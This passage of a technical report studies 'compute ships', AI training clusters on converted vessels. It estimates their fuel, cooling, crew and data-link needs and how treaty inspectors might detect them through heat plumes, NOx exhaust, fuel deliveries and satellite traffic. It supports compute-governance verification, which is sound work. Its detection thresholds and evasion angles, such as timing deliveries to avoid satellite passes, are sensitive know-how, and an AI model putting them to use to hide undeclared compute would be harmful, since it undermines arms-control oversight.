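fuel per day = electrical power × seconds in a day ÷ (engine efficiency × energy in the fuel)

A kilogram of diesel contains about 42.7 megajoules, and a good medium-speed engine turns about 48% of that into electricity. A 10 MW cluster would therefore need 10 × 86,400 ÷ (0.48 × 42.7) kg of diesel a day, or about 42 tons, and a 100 MW cluster would need about 420 tons. Over six months, that comes to about 7,700 and 77,000 tons. At 10 MW, the six-month supply would weigh at least 28 times as much as the racks.

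These figures cover only the computing equipment. Operators of the Chinese seabed data center off Shanghai claim that cooling and other overheads add about 15% to its power use. A ship with the same overhead would need about 48 tons of fuel a day for 10 MW of computing equipment and 485 tons for 100 MW. A cluster does not always run at full power, which would offset some of the increase.

Ordinary ships of the same size use much less fuel. A cargo ship 100 meters long might have a main engine of about 3 MW and burn 13 tons a day at full power. At anchor, it might need half a megawatt for lights, pumps and other equipment, which takes about 2 tons of fuel a day. A 10 MW compute ship at anchor would use about 20 times as much. A very large container ship with a 50 MW engine burns about 210 tons a day at full power, half as much as a 100 MW cluster.

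The more of its hull a compute ship used for fuel tanks, the less often it would need to refuel. The amounts in this table are typical figures, except for the last, which assumes the tanker *Bella 1* filled its 2-million-barrel capacity with diesel.

| Fuel on board | Example | Supply for 10 MW | Supply for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tons | fuel tanks of a 100-meter cargo ship | 12 days | just over 1 day |
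| 5,000 tons | most of that ship's total carrying capacity | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10,000 tons | fuel tanks of a very large container ship | 8 months | 24 days |
| 270,000 tons | cargo tanks of the *Bella 1* | more than 17 years | 21 months |

A small cargo ship converted to hold a 10 MW cluster would need a fuel delivery about every 12 days if it kept its original tanks. Extra tanks in the cargo holds could reduce that to one or two deliveries in six months, but they would leave less room for the racks and generators. A 100 MW cluster in a hull the size of a car carrier would probably need fuel every few weeks. In a large tanker, a single load could last six months.

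Frequent fuel deliveries are therefore likely, because a ship with ordinary tanks would need them. A government could avoid them by paying for a ship far bigger than the chips require and loading tens of thousands of tons of fuel before the start.

### Cooling with seawater

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a 10 MW cluster needs about 10 MW of cooling. At Nautilus's floating data center in Stockton, a closed loop of fresh water carries heat from the computers to a heat exchanger, where river water absorbs it. The river water returns about 2.5°C warmer, according to DCD's *AI company to deploy 2.5MW at Nautilus Stockton floating data center*.

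The flow of water follows from the heat and the temperature rise:

water flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

Warming a kilogram of seawater by one degree takes about 4 kilojoules. At Stockton's temperature rise of 2.5°C, removing 10 MW of heat would take 10,000 ÷ (4 × 2.5) = 1,000 kg of seawater a second, or about one cubic meter. A 100 MW cluster would need ten cubic meters a second. If the designers let the water warm by 10°C instead, they could pump a quarter as much. Large ships move water at similar rates when they fill or empty their ballast tanks.

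Diesel generators also need cooling. At 48% efficiency, they produce slightly more heat than electricity. Some of that heat leaves through the exhaust, and most of the rest goes into the cooling water. The ship's seawater system would have to cool both the computers and the engines.

Warm seas make cooling harder but not impractical. Older air-cooled servers may need refrigeration when the seawater is 30°C, which increases power demand. The newest racks pass liquid directly over the chips and can use warmer water, so tropical seawater could often cool them without refrigeration.

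Complita described cooling as the most critical and complex system on a floating data center. The water intakes need more attention than the water temperature. They have to keep out debris and sea life while passing very large amounts of water. Barnacles and other organisms also grow inside pipes and heat exchangers, so a ship would need chemical treatment or duplicate systems that the crew could clean one at a time.

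### Motion, salt and vibration

Most existing plans avoid the open sea. Samsung is considering sheltered inland waterways to reduce the risk from hurricanes, and MOL's later project with Hitachi would keep its converted ships in port. Complita told Marine Link that motion is a small risk in a protected harbor but a serious design concern offshore, where it can affect servers, cooling systems and generators.

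Proper supports can hold the racks in place when the ship rolls. A 10-degree roll pulls a 1.5-ton rack sideways with a force of about 0.26 tons (1.5 × sin 10°), and shipbuilders routinely secure heavier machinery against larger rolls. Small parts are a greater worry, because months of rolling and engine vibration could loosen cables, optical connectors and coolant fittings, and an AI cluster has thousands of each.

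Salt is another threat because it can corrode metal contacts and, when damp, conduct electricity between parts that should stay separate. A sealed, dry room should prevent much of this damage. Microsoft's seabed experiment, in which 864 servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, offers some support for this. Kshetri's *AI Companies Look to the Ocean* lists low humidity, little oxygen, steady temperatures and the absence of people as possible reasons. A compute ship could also keep its air dry, but it would have waves, engine vibration and technicians opening the racks.

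Tests of AI hardware under these conditions are only beginning. Samsung and the server maker Supermicro have agreed to check whether AI servers can withstand vibration, tilt, salt and humidity for several years. A trial of a containerized data center at a pier in Yokohama is measuring how it withstands salt and vibration until about March 2027. Neither will show directly how a large training cluster performs in the open ocean.

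Smaller computers have been used at sea for longer. Warships depend on them, and seismic survey ships have carried clusters to process their data on board. A six-month test is much shorter than the service life a commercial owner would expect. A 10 MW cluster in a sheltered bay seems technically achievable with today's equipment, but failures would be more likely in rough open water.

### Repairs, spare parts and crew

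A large training run stops often because so many chips have to work together. The Llama 3 cluster's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips give a simple estimate for other sizes:

interruptions per day = 419 ÷ (54 × 16,384) × number of chips

At this rate, 10,000 H100s would have about 5 interruptions a day and 100,000 would have about 47, or one every half hour. Over six months, that would be about 860 and 8,600 interruptions. The rate dates from 2024, and newer chips may fail more or less often. Newer chips are also more powerful, so fewer are needed for the same capacity. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s and failed at the same rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about 2 interruptions a day.

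Most interruptions do not need immediate repair. The software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, it can swap in a spare server that is already connected and resume from the last checkpoint. Meta reported only three significant manual interventions in the 54 days. But broken hardware accumulates, and the cluster eventually runs out of spares unless people repair it.

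Meta linked about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If half of those required a new part, 10,000 H100s would need about 340 replacements in six months and 100,000 would need about 3,400, or about 3% of the number of chips. Even several thousand chips would fit in a small part of the hull, so the operator could bring all the spares at the start, and a delivery of parts halfway through would be convenient but not essential.

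If each replacement takes two technicians three hours, then based on these numbers the smaller cluster would need about 11 hours of labor a day and the larger one about 110. With day and night shifts and specialists in cooling, networks and electrical systems, the smaller ship might carry 6 to 10 technicians and the larger one 25 to 40. Each would also need sailors and engineers to run the ship and its generators. Total crews of roughly 20 to 30 for the smaller ship and 50 to 80 for the larger one seem plausible, but no existing ship is directly comparable.

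A crew could stay aboard for the whole six months, because many seafarers work contracts of four to nine months. Food would not be a constraint either, since 30 people eating 3 kg a day each would need about 16 tons, less than the weight of fuel the cluster uses in half a day.

The generators would also need regular maintenance. Six months of continuous operation is about 4,400 hours, and engineers have to stop engines to change filters, injectors and other worn parts. Complita said that floating data centers need enough duplicate equipment to keep running during this work, because they cannot stop and go to a shipyard. For example, a ship might meet a 10 MW demand with three 5 MW engines, keeping one as a spare.

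A cluster used only for training could operate with less backup than a commercial data center. Customers of a cloud service expect it to work at all times, whereas a training run can resume from a checkpoint after a power cut. If the cluster worked 80% of the time, for instance, a run that would take just under five months on a perfectly reliable cluster would take six.

### What must pass through the data link

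During training, the chips exchange results over cables many times a minute. This produces enormous traffic, but almost all of it can stay inside the ship.

The operator can load the training data before departure. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 4 bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. Sending the same data over a satellite link at 100 megabits a second would take about 56 days. Images and video need more space, but a few racks of storage could hold many petabytes.

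The finished model is smaller still. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which occupy 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Ship terminals usually send data more slowly than they receive it. At 20 megabits a second, the upload would take just under four days, or someone could carry the model ashore on a single drive. Managers on land might want progress reports and error logs during training, but these need very little capacity. The crew could also manage the run without any outside link.

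Some newer forms of training need more contact with the outside world. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for good results. Coding and mathematics problems can run entirely on board, but tasks that involve searching live websites need an internet connection. The operator could replace many of those websites with stored copies.

The satellite services that MOL has tried on its ships, including Starlink, would therefore be enough for a cluster that trained a model alone. Data Center Frontier argues that floating platforms linked by satellite are a poor choice for training frontier models. That objection applies to training spread over many small platforms, such as the wave-powered ones the American startup Panthalassa is developing, rather than to a cluster that fits inside one hull.

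Upload speed would be a constraint if a compute ship had to train a model jointly with other sites. With the usual method, every site exchanges corrections to the whole model after each training step. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3 model, that could mean sending 810 gigabytes about every 10 seconds, or roughly 650 gigabits a second. This is more than 30,000 times the assumed upload speed of 20 megabits a second.

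Researchers have developed methods that exchange corrections much less often. If the ship exchanged them only every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, and compressed the data to a quarter of its size, it would still have to send about 320 megabits a second, 16 times the assumed upload speed. Many terminals or a special high-capacity link might provide that speed. Exchanging corrections even less often might lower the required speed enough, but would make the result somewhat worse. A fiber-optic cable would provide enough capacity, but the ship could not move while connected to it.

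Running a finished model for users is easier over a satellite link. A million tokens a second would take about 32 megabits a second as plain text, before encryption and other overhead. That is more than the 20 megabits a second assumed for one terminal, but two terminals could carry it. Panthalassa plans to have its platforms receive requests and send answers by satellite.

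## Heat, exhaust, radio links and supply visits

Analysts already use satellite images to find large AI data centers on land, mainly by recognizing their cooling equipment. A ship does not need that equipment because it can pump its heat into the sea. Inspectors would have to look for other signs of a heavy electrical load, such as warm water, engine exhaust, radio links and visits from supply vessels. These signs matter most for confirming what a ship carries.

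### Why methods for land sites transfer poorly

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or existing databases. They then search satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies cooling equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large sites.

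Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. They count the fans, measure their diameter and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, its estimates of computing power were between 77% and 118% of that value.

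On a ship, seawater pumps and heat exchangers below deck can replace a land site's chillers and cooling towers. The generators are in the engine room, and a self-powered ship needs no grid substation. A ship also lacks the early signs of a land site, which begins with months of visible ground clearing and usually needs local building and air-quality permits. A hull under conversion looks much like the others in the shipyard.

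These methods miss some data centers even on land. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, partly because it leaves out most older sites, and warns that many sites below 100 MW may escape notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. A 10 MW ship would be small for these methods even with its chillers on deck.

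### How much a ship warms the sea

Suppose a moored ship releases heat at a rate *P* into a current. The current has speed *u*, and the heat mixes through a band of water of width *w* and depth *h*. Each second, a volume of water *u · w · h* flows past and carries the heat away. Warming one cubic meter of seawater by one degree takes about 4 million joules, written ρc (density times heat capacity). The temperature rise is therefore:

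ΔT = P / (ρc · u · w · h)

A current of 0.3 meters a second carries 75 cubic meters of water a second through a band 50 meters wide and 5 meters deep. Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, so 100 MW of heat raises the water's temperature by 100 million ÷ (4 million × 75), or about 0.33°C. For 10 MW, the rise is 0.03°C.

The American Landsat satellites are the main civilian satellites that could look for such a plume in detail. Their thermal pixels are 100 meters across, so a band 50 meters wide fills half a pixel, and the pixel shows half the temperature rise. The table also includes a slower current, such as a sheltered bay might have.

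| Current | Heat released | Warming in the band | Average over a Landsat pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 10 MW | 0.03°C | 0.02°C |
| 0.3 m/s | 100 MW | 0.33°C | 0.17°C |
| 0.05 m/s | 10 MW | 0.2°C | 0.1°C |
| 0.05 m/s | 100 MW | 2°C | 1°C |

A ship that generates its own power would warm the water about half as much again, because its engines also need cooling.

Teague and colleagues cite natural variation in sea-surface temperature of 0.3 to 0.5°C, even in the steadier ocean basins. In a 0.3 m/s current, the temperature rise in a 100 MW ship's plume would be within or close to that range, and a 10 MW ship's would be far below it. This comparison somewhat understates how detectable a plume is, since the variation is over time and an analyst would compare the plume with nearby water in the same image. But coastal water also varies from place to place, because rivers, sun-warmed shallows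 and factory outfalls all produce warm areas.

Much larger plumes are easy to follow. Teague and colleagues mention a satellite study that tracked warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear power station in South Korea for up to 100 km. A nuclear station releases about twice as much heat as electricity, so that plume carried roughly 80 times as much heat as a self-powered 100 MW ship would put into the sea.

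Satellites could realistically detect a 100 MW ship by its warm water only in a calm bay under clear skies. They would be of little use for detecting a 10 MW ship this way, but a patrol boat with a thermometer could measure the water beside the hull. The water leaving the cooling pipes might be 2.5 to 10°C warmer than the sea before it mixed.

### Thermal cameras and hot metal

The British company SatVu has developed satellites with much sharper thermal cameras, whose pixels are 3.5 meters across. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that its images show when a data center starts up, because chillers, substations and cooling plant become warmer. One such image shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company's first satellite probably took the image before failing in December 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency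 mining center*. SatVu gives no error rates for its method.

SatVu's newer camera, on HotSat-2, is poorly suited to measuring sea temperature. It records infrared light at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Teague and colleagues explain that instruments that measure sea temperature accurately compare two bands, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air. Those instruments have much larger pixels. Water at 17°C also emits about 17 times as much light at 11 micrometers as at 4, so HotSat-2's camera has less light to measure. By day, reflected sunlight makes the measurement harder.

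The same band is very good for finding hot metal. At 4 micrometers, a surface at 300°C emits about 460 times as much light as one at 17°C, but only about 10 times as much at 11 micrometers. If one square meter of exhaust pipe at 300°C were visible from above, it would make a 3.5-meter pixel nearly 40 times as bright as the sea around it.

A cargo ship at anchor normally runs a single small generator, so inspectors would have a reason to look closer if images taken weeks apart showed several large exhausts still hot on a ship that had not moved. A hot funnel alone is not suspicious, because every ship with a running engine has one. Inspectors would need to know where to look, since one SatVu scene covers only 16 square kilometers. They would also need clear skies, because thick cloud blocks infrared light, although SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather".

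### What satellites have measured in ship exhaust

The heat of an engine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide, and ozone outside the funnel turns much of it into nitrogen dioxide. The two gases together are called NOx. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs blue and violet light, so a satellite can measure it in reflected sunlight. TROPOMI, on the European satellite Sentinel-5P, is the best instrument for this with worldwide coverage. It observes most places about once a day, in the early afternoon, with pixels a few kilometers across.

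TROPOMI can detect the plumes of some individual ships. *TROPOMI-based NOx emission estimates of individual ships* (Rieß, van Vliet and Boersma, 2024) covers 130 plumes over the Mediterranean in 2019, mostly from container ships. The ships emitted an average of 76 grams of NOx a second, or about 270 kg an hour, and the highest rate was 240 grams a second. The sample includes only plumes the researchers could find, so the average for all ships is probably lower. They found plumes most often in the eastern Mediterranean in summer, when ozone is plentiful and winds are moderate.

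*Machine learning-based NO2 estimation from seagoing ships using TROPOMI/S5P satellite data* (Kurchaba, 2024) tests how small a ship TROPOMI can detect. Kurchaba divided images of four sea areas into 80 by 80 km squares, used AIS to label the squares with and without ships, and trained a program to tell them apart. In the Mediterranean and the Arabian Sea, ships shorter than 150 meters or slower than 10 knots were below the detection limit. In the Bay of Biscay, the limit was about 100 meters and 8 knots.

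The program was not very reliable even above those limits. Kurchaba scored it by how often it ranked a square with a ship above a square without one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. It scored about 0.71 in the Mediterranean and the Bay of Biscay, and about 0.6 in the other two areas. Its score in the Mediterranean rose above 0.8 when she kept only the squares with the highest expected emissions.

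These limits do not apply directly to a moored compute ship. Kurchaba estimated each ship's emissions by multiplying the square of its length by the cube of its speed, which gives zero for a ship at anchor, however much fuel it burns. She also labeled squares as empty if they contained only ships moving at less than 6 knots. *Anomalous NO2 emitting ship detection with TROPOMI satellite data and machine learning* (2023) looked for ships that emit unusual amounts, which is more relevant here, but included only ships longer than 150 meters and faster than 12 knots. Neither study tested a ship that burns a lot of fuel while standing still.

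Current methods also use AIS. In *TROPOMI-Derived NOx Emissions from Sea Shipping*, Diouf, Vignesoult and colleagues (2026) use it to check that a plume comes from a large ship and to reconstruct the ship's path. Their satellite estimates agree on average with emissions modelled from AIS data, but are highly uncertain for individual ships. Without a transponder signal, an analyst would have no ship to match to the plume, although a plume in an otherwise empty sea could itself be a useful cue.

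### Could a compute ship's exhaust be visible?

The closest test so far took place on land. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured exhaust from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, an instrument that observes North America every hour from a fixed position above the equator. They rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of images, which can reveal a plume too faint to see in a single image. They also subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived.

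A medium-speed marine diesel engine without exhaust treatment emits roughly 10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. The table uses that figure to compare compute ships with the measured sources.

| Source | NOx per hour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cargo ship at anchor, 0.5 MW | 5 kg |
| Colossus 2 turbines at the level expected from their permit | 47 kg, too little to detect |
| Compute ship, 10 MW | 100 kg |
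| Average ship plume, Rieß and colleagues | 270 kg |
| Colossus 2 when first detected | 530 kg |
| Colossus 2, average after February 2026 | 870 kg |
| Compute ship, 100 MW | 1,000 kg |

An untreated 100 MW diesel ship would therefore emit more than the strongest ship plume that Rieß and colleagues measured, and would probably be detectable within a few weeks. A 10 MW ship would be much harder to detect. The random error in one of Gauld and colleagues' two-week estimates was about 213 kg an hour. If the errors were independent, averaging 13 of these estimates would reduce the error to 59 kg an hour, and a signal of 100 kg an hour would still be less than twice the error. TROPOMI would probably do worse, because it takes about one image a day instead of one an hour.

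The averaging method also needs a fixed location to average around, so it would work better for testing a suspicious ship than for searching the ocean. Inspectors could start with the large stationary objects in radar images and check the air downwind of each.

A ship's NOx emissions can depend more on the type of power plant than on the size of the cluster. Gauld and colleagues calculated that the untreated gas turbines at Colossus 2 emitted 0.93 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW ship with similar turbines would emit about as much as a 10 MW diesel ship. Many newer ships have catalytic equipment that removes most of the NOx, because the rules for some coastal waters require it. Fuel cells emit almost none, and a barge powered through a shore cable has no exhaust except from its emergency generators. A missing plume is therefore weak evidence that a ship is idle.

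Aircraft and drones can measure exhaust at much closer range. Some European authorities already fly them through ships' plumes to check the sulfur in the fuel. The same method could detect a 10 MW power plant on a suspicious ship far more reliably than a satellite can.

### A ship that lies still but burns fuel

The clearest sign of a self-powered compute ship would be high fuel use without movement. A merchant ship at anchor normally needs very little fuel, but a 10 MW compute ship would burn about three times as much as a cargo ship of the same length does at full speed. Inspectors could look for this mismatch whether or not the ship's AIS transponder was on. If the ship broadcast its true position, they could also use the AIS record to confirm that it had not moved.

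Some other vessels also use a lot of power while stationary.

| Vessel | Why it needs power | How inspectors could recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Floating power plant | sells electricity to the shore | power lines to land, a known customer |
| Drilling ship | runs thrusters to hold its position, and drills | tall derrick, licensed site, regular supply boats |
| Floating gas terminal | pumps and warms liquefied gas | gas tankers alongside, pipeline to shore |
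| Floating oil production ship | processes oil and gas from wells | flare, visiting tankers, licensed field |
| Cruise ship in port | lights, kitchens and air conditioning | leaves within a day or two |

Most of these vessels are easy to rule out. They probably number in the hundreds worldwide, most work at government-licensed sites, and their equipment is visible from above. Some gas terminals cool the surrounding water instead of heating it, because they use seawater to warm the gas. A vessel that burned 40 tons of fuel a day at anchor and fitted none of these descriptions would be a strong candidate for boarding.

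Floating power plants are the most difficult to rule out. The planned MOL and Kinetics ship would take its electricity from a power ship alongside, so the exhaust would come from a vessel that normally burns fuel at a mooring. Inspectors would then have to trace the electricity. They could check whether cables reach the shore and whether the local grid operator's purchases match the plant's output.

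Inspectors also cannot tell from high fuel use what the electricity is for. The Bitcoin mine in Texas has the same outward signs as an AI data center, including hot chillers and busy substations. At sea, inspectors would have to go aboard to find out whether the machines contained AI chips.

Paper records are another way to find the mismatch. International rules require ships of 5,000 gross tonnage or more to report each year how much fuel they used and how far they sailed. Suppliers must also give each ship a delivery note for its fuel, and the ship keeps the note for three years. A commercial ship that used a lot of fuel but barely moved would stand out in these records if its owner reported honestly. A 100-meter ship may be too small to need the annual report, and naval auxiliaries are exempt.

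### Satellite terminals

A compute ship that communicates with land would probably use a satellite terminal. The terminal's signal is harder to intercept than a navigation radar's, because a radar sweeps its beam around the horizon while the terminal points a weak, narrow beam at one satellite. The width of the beam, as an angle, is roughly:

beam width = wavelength ÷ antenna width

A flat antenna half a meter wide that transmits at 14 GHz has a beam about 2.4 degrees wide. At a height of 550 km, where many communications satellites orbit, the beam is about 23 km across. A listening satellite outside the beam would receive only the signal that leaks in other directions, perhaps a thousandth as strong or less. Older and smaller terminals that transmit near 1.6 GHz spread their signals over tens of degrees, so other satellites can receive them more easily.

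The company that runs the satellite service can locate the ship much more easily. Modern networks generally need a terminal's location to point a beam at it and to apply the rules of the country it is in. If the company cooperated, an inspecting body could therefore learn the ship's position without intercepting any signals. A government that used its own communications satellites would avoid this exposure.

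Finding a terminal on a ship would reveal little about the ship's purpose, since ships of every kind carry them for safety messages, business and crew internet. The amount of traffic might reveal more, because most crews download far more than they upload. A steady upload of tens of megabits a second from a cargo ship would be unusual and could mean that the ship was serving an AI model to users. A ship that only trained a model could send almost nothing for months, so radio silence would not indicate whether a ship was training one.

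### Finding fuel deliveries

Fuel deliveries require another vessel to come alongside for hours, and analysts already look for such meetings to catch oil smugglers. They usually search AIS data for two ships that stay within 500 meters of each other for at least two hours, as in Global Fishing Watch's encounter rule. *Automatic Detection of Dark Ship-to-Ship Transfers using Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024) also required the ships to be moving at less than 1 knot. At an anchorage in the Kerch Strait, this rule found more than 12,000 transfers between January 2021 and September 2023.

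That rule fails if either transponder is off, so Ballinger used the AIS results to train a neural network on photographs with 3-meter pixels. The network learned to recognize four types of ship and two types of transfer from about 20,000 labeled examples. When it found a transfer, the software searched for AIS signals within 500 meters and 12 hours of it. The software counted the transfer as dark if fewer than two ships had broadcast in that range, and it found 402 dark transfers in all.

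The network's F1 score on test images was 0.97, much higher than the scores for finding ships in radar images. But the test images came from the same anchorage as the training images and probably often showed the same ships, so the score may be lower elsewhere. The score also measures only how well the network classifies ships and transfers in photographs. Nobody independently confirmed the 402 dark transfers, and some may have been cases of poor AIS reception. The count may also miss some dark transfers, because a passing ship that broadcast AIS within 500 meters on the same day could make a dark transfer look normal.

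One ship's transponder can be enough to reveal a meeting with a dark ship. The Russian tanker *Vladimir Monomakh* was broadcasting during 22 of the suspected transfers, while the ship beside it was not. In one case, the tanker's reported draught changed by 0.6 meters about two hours after the photograph, which suggests it had unloaded oil. A fuel tanker that regularly stopped in an empty part of the sea and left riding higher in the water could lead inspectors to a dark compute ship.

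Cloud limits how many deliveries satellites can photograph. Ballinger had usable images on 55% of days. Suppose a 10 MW ship with ordinary fuel tanks needs a six-hour delivery every 12 days, at a random time of day. A satellite that passes once a day has a 25% chance of passing during a given delivery, so the chance of a usable photograph is 0.25 × 0.55, or about 14%. Over 15 deliveries in six months, the chance of photographing at least one is about 89%. With two deliveries, it falls to 26%.

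A 100 MW ship that carried 10,000 tons of fuel would need about seven deliveries in six months. If each took a full day, the chance of a satellite photographing at least one would be over 99%. All these figures assume the ship is near a coast, where daily images exist, and that the crew does not time deliveries to avoid the satellite.

Even a clear photograph of a fuel delivery is weak evidence of a compute ship, because ships routinely refuel at sea and at anchor. The monitoring company SynMax says it has detected 143,401 ship-to-ship meetings in satellite images and 331,227 in AIS data, but it gives no error rate. It distinguishes ordinary refueling from suspected smuggling by the location, the ships involved and whether they are under sanctions. A compute ship supplied by a legitimate fuel company might pass all three checks.

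Inspectors would do better to look for repeated fuel deliveries. An anchored cargo ship that uses 2 tons of fuel a day can run for eight months on 500 tons. If a tanker visited such a ship every 12 days and the ship never left, the fuel would have to be going to something beyond the ship's ordinary needs. This check works on ships that broadcast truthfully, which most methods for finding dark vessels would overlook.

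### Crew changes and spare parts

Crew changes and parts deliveries would be harder to notice. A launch that carries a dozen people is usually too small to show up in wide-area radar images, and a helicopter may spend only minutes on deck. The ship could also reduce the number of visits by keeping technicians aboard for six months and by carrying spare parts from the start or receiving them with the fuel. Offshore platforms and anchored merchant ships routinely receive such visits, so a single one would be weak evidence of a compute ship.

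Coastal radar and patrols might still detect regular supply visits that satellites miss. Owners usually leave only a small crew on an idle ship, so regular boatloads of people and crates to a supposedly idle one would suggest that something on board needed constant attention. Port agents, boat crews and helicopter pilots would also each have seen part of the traffic.

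## Could a compute ship stay unidentified for months?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how easily inspectors could find a compute ship. The closest work is Teague and colleagues' September 2026 assessment of seabed data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cover hidden data centers on land. A ship differs from both kinds of site, so only some of their findings apply.

### How detectable is a seabed cluster?

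Teague and colleagues considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 to 200 MW. They assumed that 75 to 100 sealed pods would house it, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed about 35 meters down.

To judge whether satellites could detect its heat, they calculated the slowest current that would keep the warming below 0.3°C, the low end of natural variation. If 200 MW of heat mixes through a band of water 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, that current is:

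200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) = 0.17 meters a second

Coastal currents are usually much faster than this, so thermal satellites would probably miss the cluster. In almost still water, 150 MW would warm the sea by 0.7 to 2.4°C, depending on how deep the heat mixes. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would have to avoid coves and sheltered inlets, where secret construction might otherwise be easiest.

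The hum of the transformers is slightly easier to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels at one meter, on the scale used for underwater sound. A hydrophone could pick out the hum at about 75 decibels, so the sound could lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way and still be detectable. In shallow water, the loss is roughly:

loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters)

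The formula for how sound weakens with distance gives a range of 3 to 60 km for a hydrophone to detect the ship's hum. Over long distances, shallow water weakens sound more than the formula predicts, so the final estimate is 5 to 20 km. The hydrophone would therefore probably have to be inside the suspect state's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. A standard listening buoy works for at most eight hours. Confirming that the hum came from a data center would probably take an underwater drone with sonar.

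The best chance of discovery comes while the violator is building the site. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs. These commercial ships carry AIS. Teague and colleagues also assume that only 20 to 30 shipyards could build the pods, and satellites can watch those yards. Monitoring construction fails if the violator lays the cable before an agreement begins, or if the work looks like an ordinary commercial project, although repairs would still bring ships back to the site.

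China's data center off Shanghai is easier to see because part of it stands above the water. Covert Shores' *China deploys world's first proper Offshore Data Centre* reports that the center's transformer structure, which stands in a large wind farm, is visible in satellite images. Work on the seabed began in 2023, about two years before the builders added the visible part.

Teague and colleagues judge that violating a treaty would be much harder on the seabed than on land. A data center in a mine would be easier to repair. One disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without attracting attention. They nevertheless advise intelligence agencies to monitor underwater projects.

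### Which of these findings apply to a ship

The result on heat mostly applies to compute ships. A ship releases its heat near the surface, where satellites can measure it more easily, but even a 100 MW ship would probably stand out only in calm water.

A compute ship's sound would be even harder to interpret than a hum from an empty patch of seabed, because people expect ships to run generators. Inspectors would have easier access on the high seas, where they could lower a hydrophone near the ship without entering any country's territorial waters.

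Inspectors looking for a compute ship would lose the two early signs that Teague and colleagues consider most useful, the use of cable ships and the use of specialized yards. A ship that generates its own power needs no submarine cable, and a barge at a quay needs only a short connection to the shore. Many more yards can convert a cargo ship than can build large pressure vessels.

A ship's crew can also make repairs that would be difficult on the seabed. But a ship is probably still harder to hide than a disguised factory on land, which can take power from the grid and send its workers home each night. A ship at sea needs fuel and a crew, and anyone overhead can photograph its hull.

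### What the 10 MW limit on land means

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect this last task to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

The main evidence concerns cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents is fairly small, but it has cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out. A site for 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site for 100 fits in a shipping container.

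Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that land sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. The figure comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers. It found every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that gap, and a better program might lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site.

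They think that if the owner conceals the site, inspectors cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. This range, which they describe as very uncertain, covers both sizes of compute ship considered here.

The 10 MW limit does not apply to ships, because a ship needs no cooling towers. In that respect, even a compute ship whose owner makes no effort to hide it resembles a concealed land site. Electricity records could help identify a barge that takes power from the shore, but a steady 10 MW load could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

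### One ship among 30,000

Inspectors looking for unconcealed sites on land would have a fairly short list to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. At sea, inspectors would have to start with ships of every kind.

Suppose there are 30,000 non-fishing ships to check, a round number chosen for illustration, and one of them is a compute ship. Inspectors have a test that always flags the compute ship and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces:

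30,000 × 0.01 = 300 innocent suspects

Although the test is correct 99% of the time, a flagged ship therefore has only a 1 in 301 chance of being the right one, because innocent ships are so much more common.

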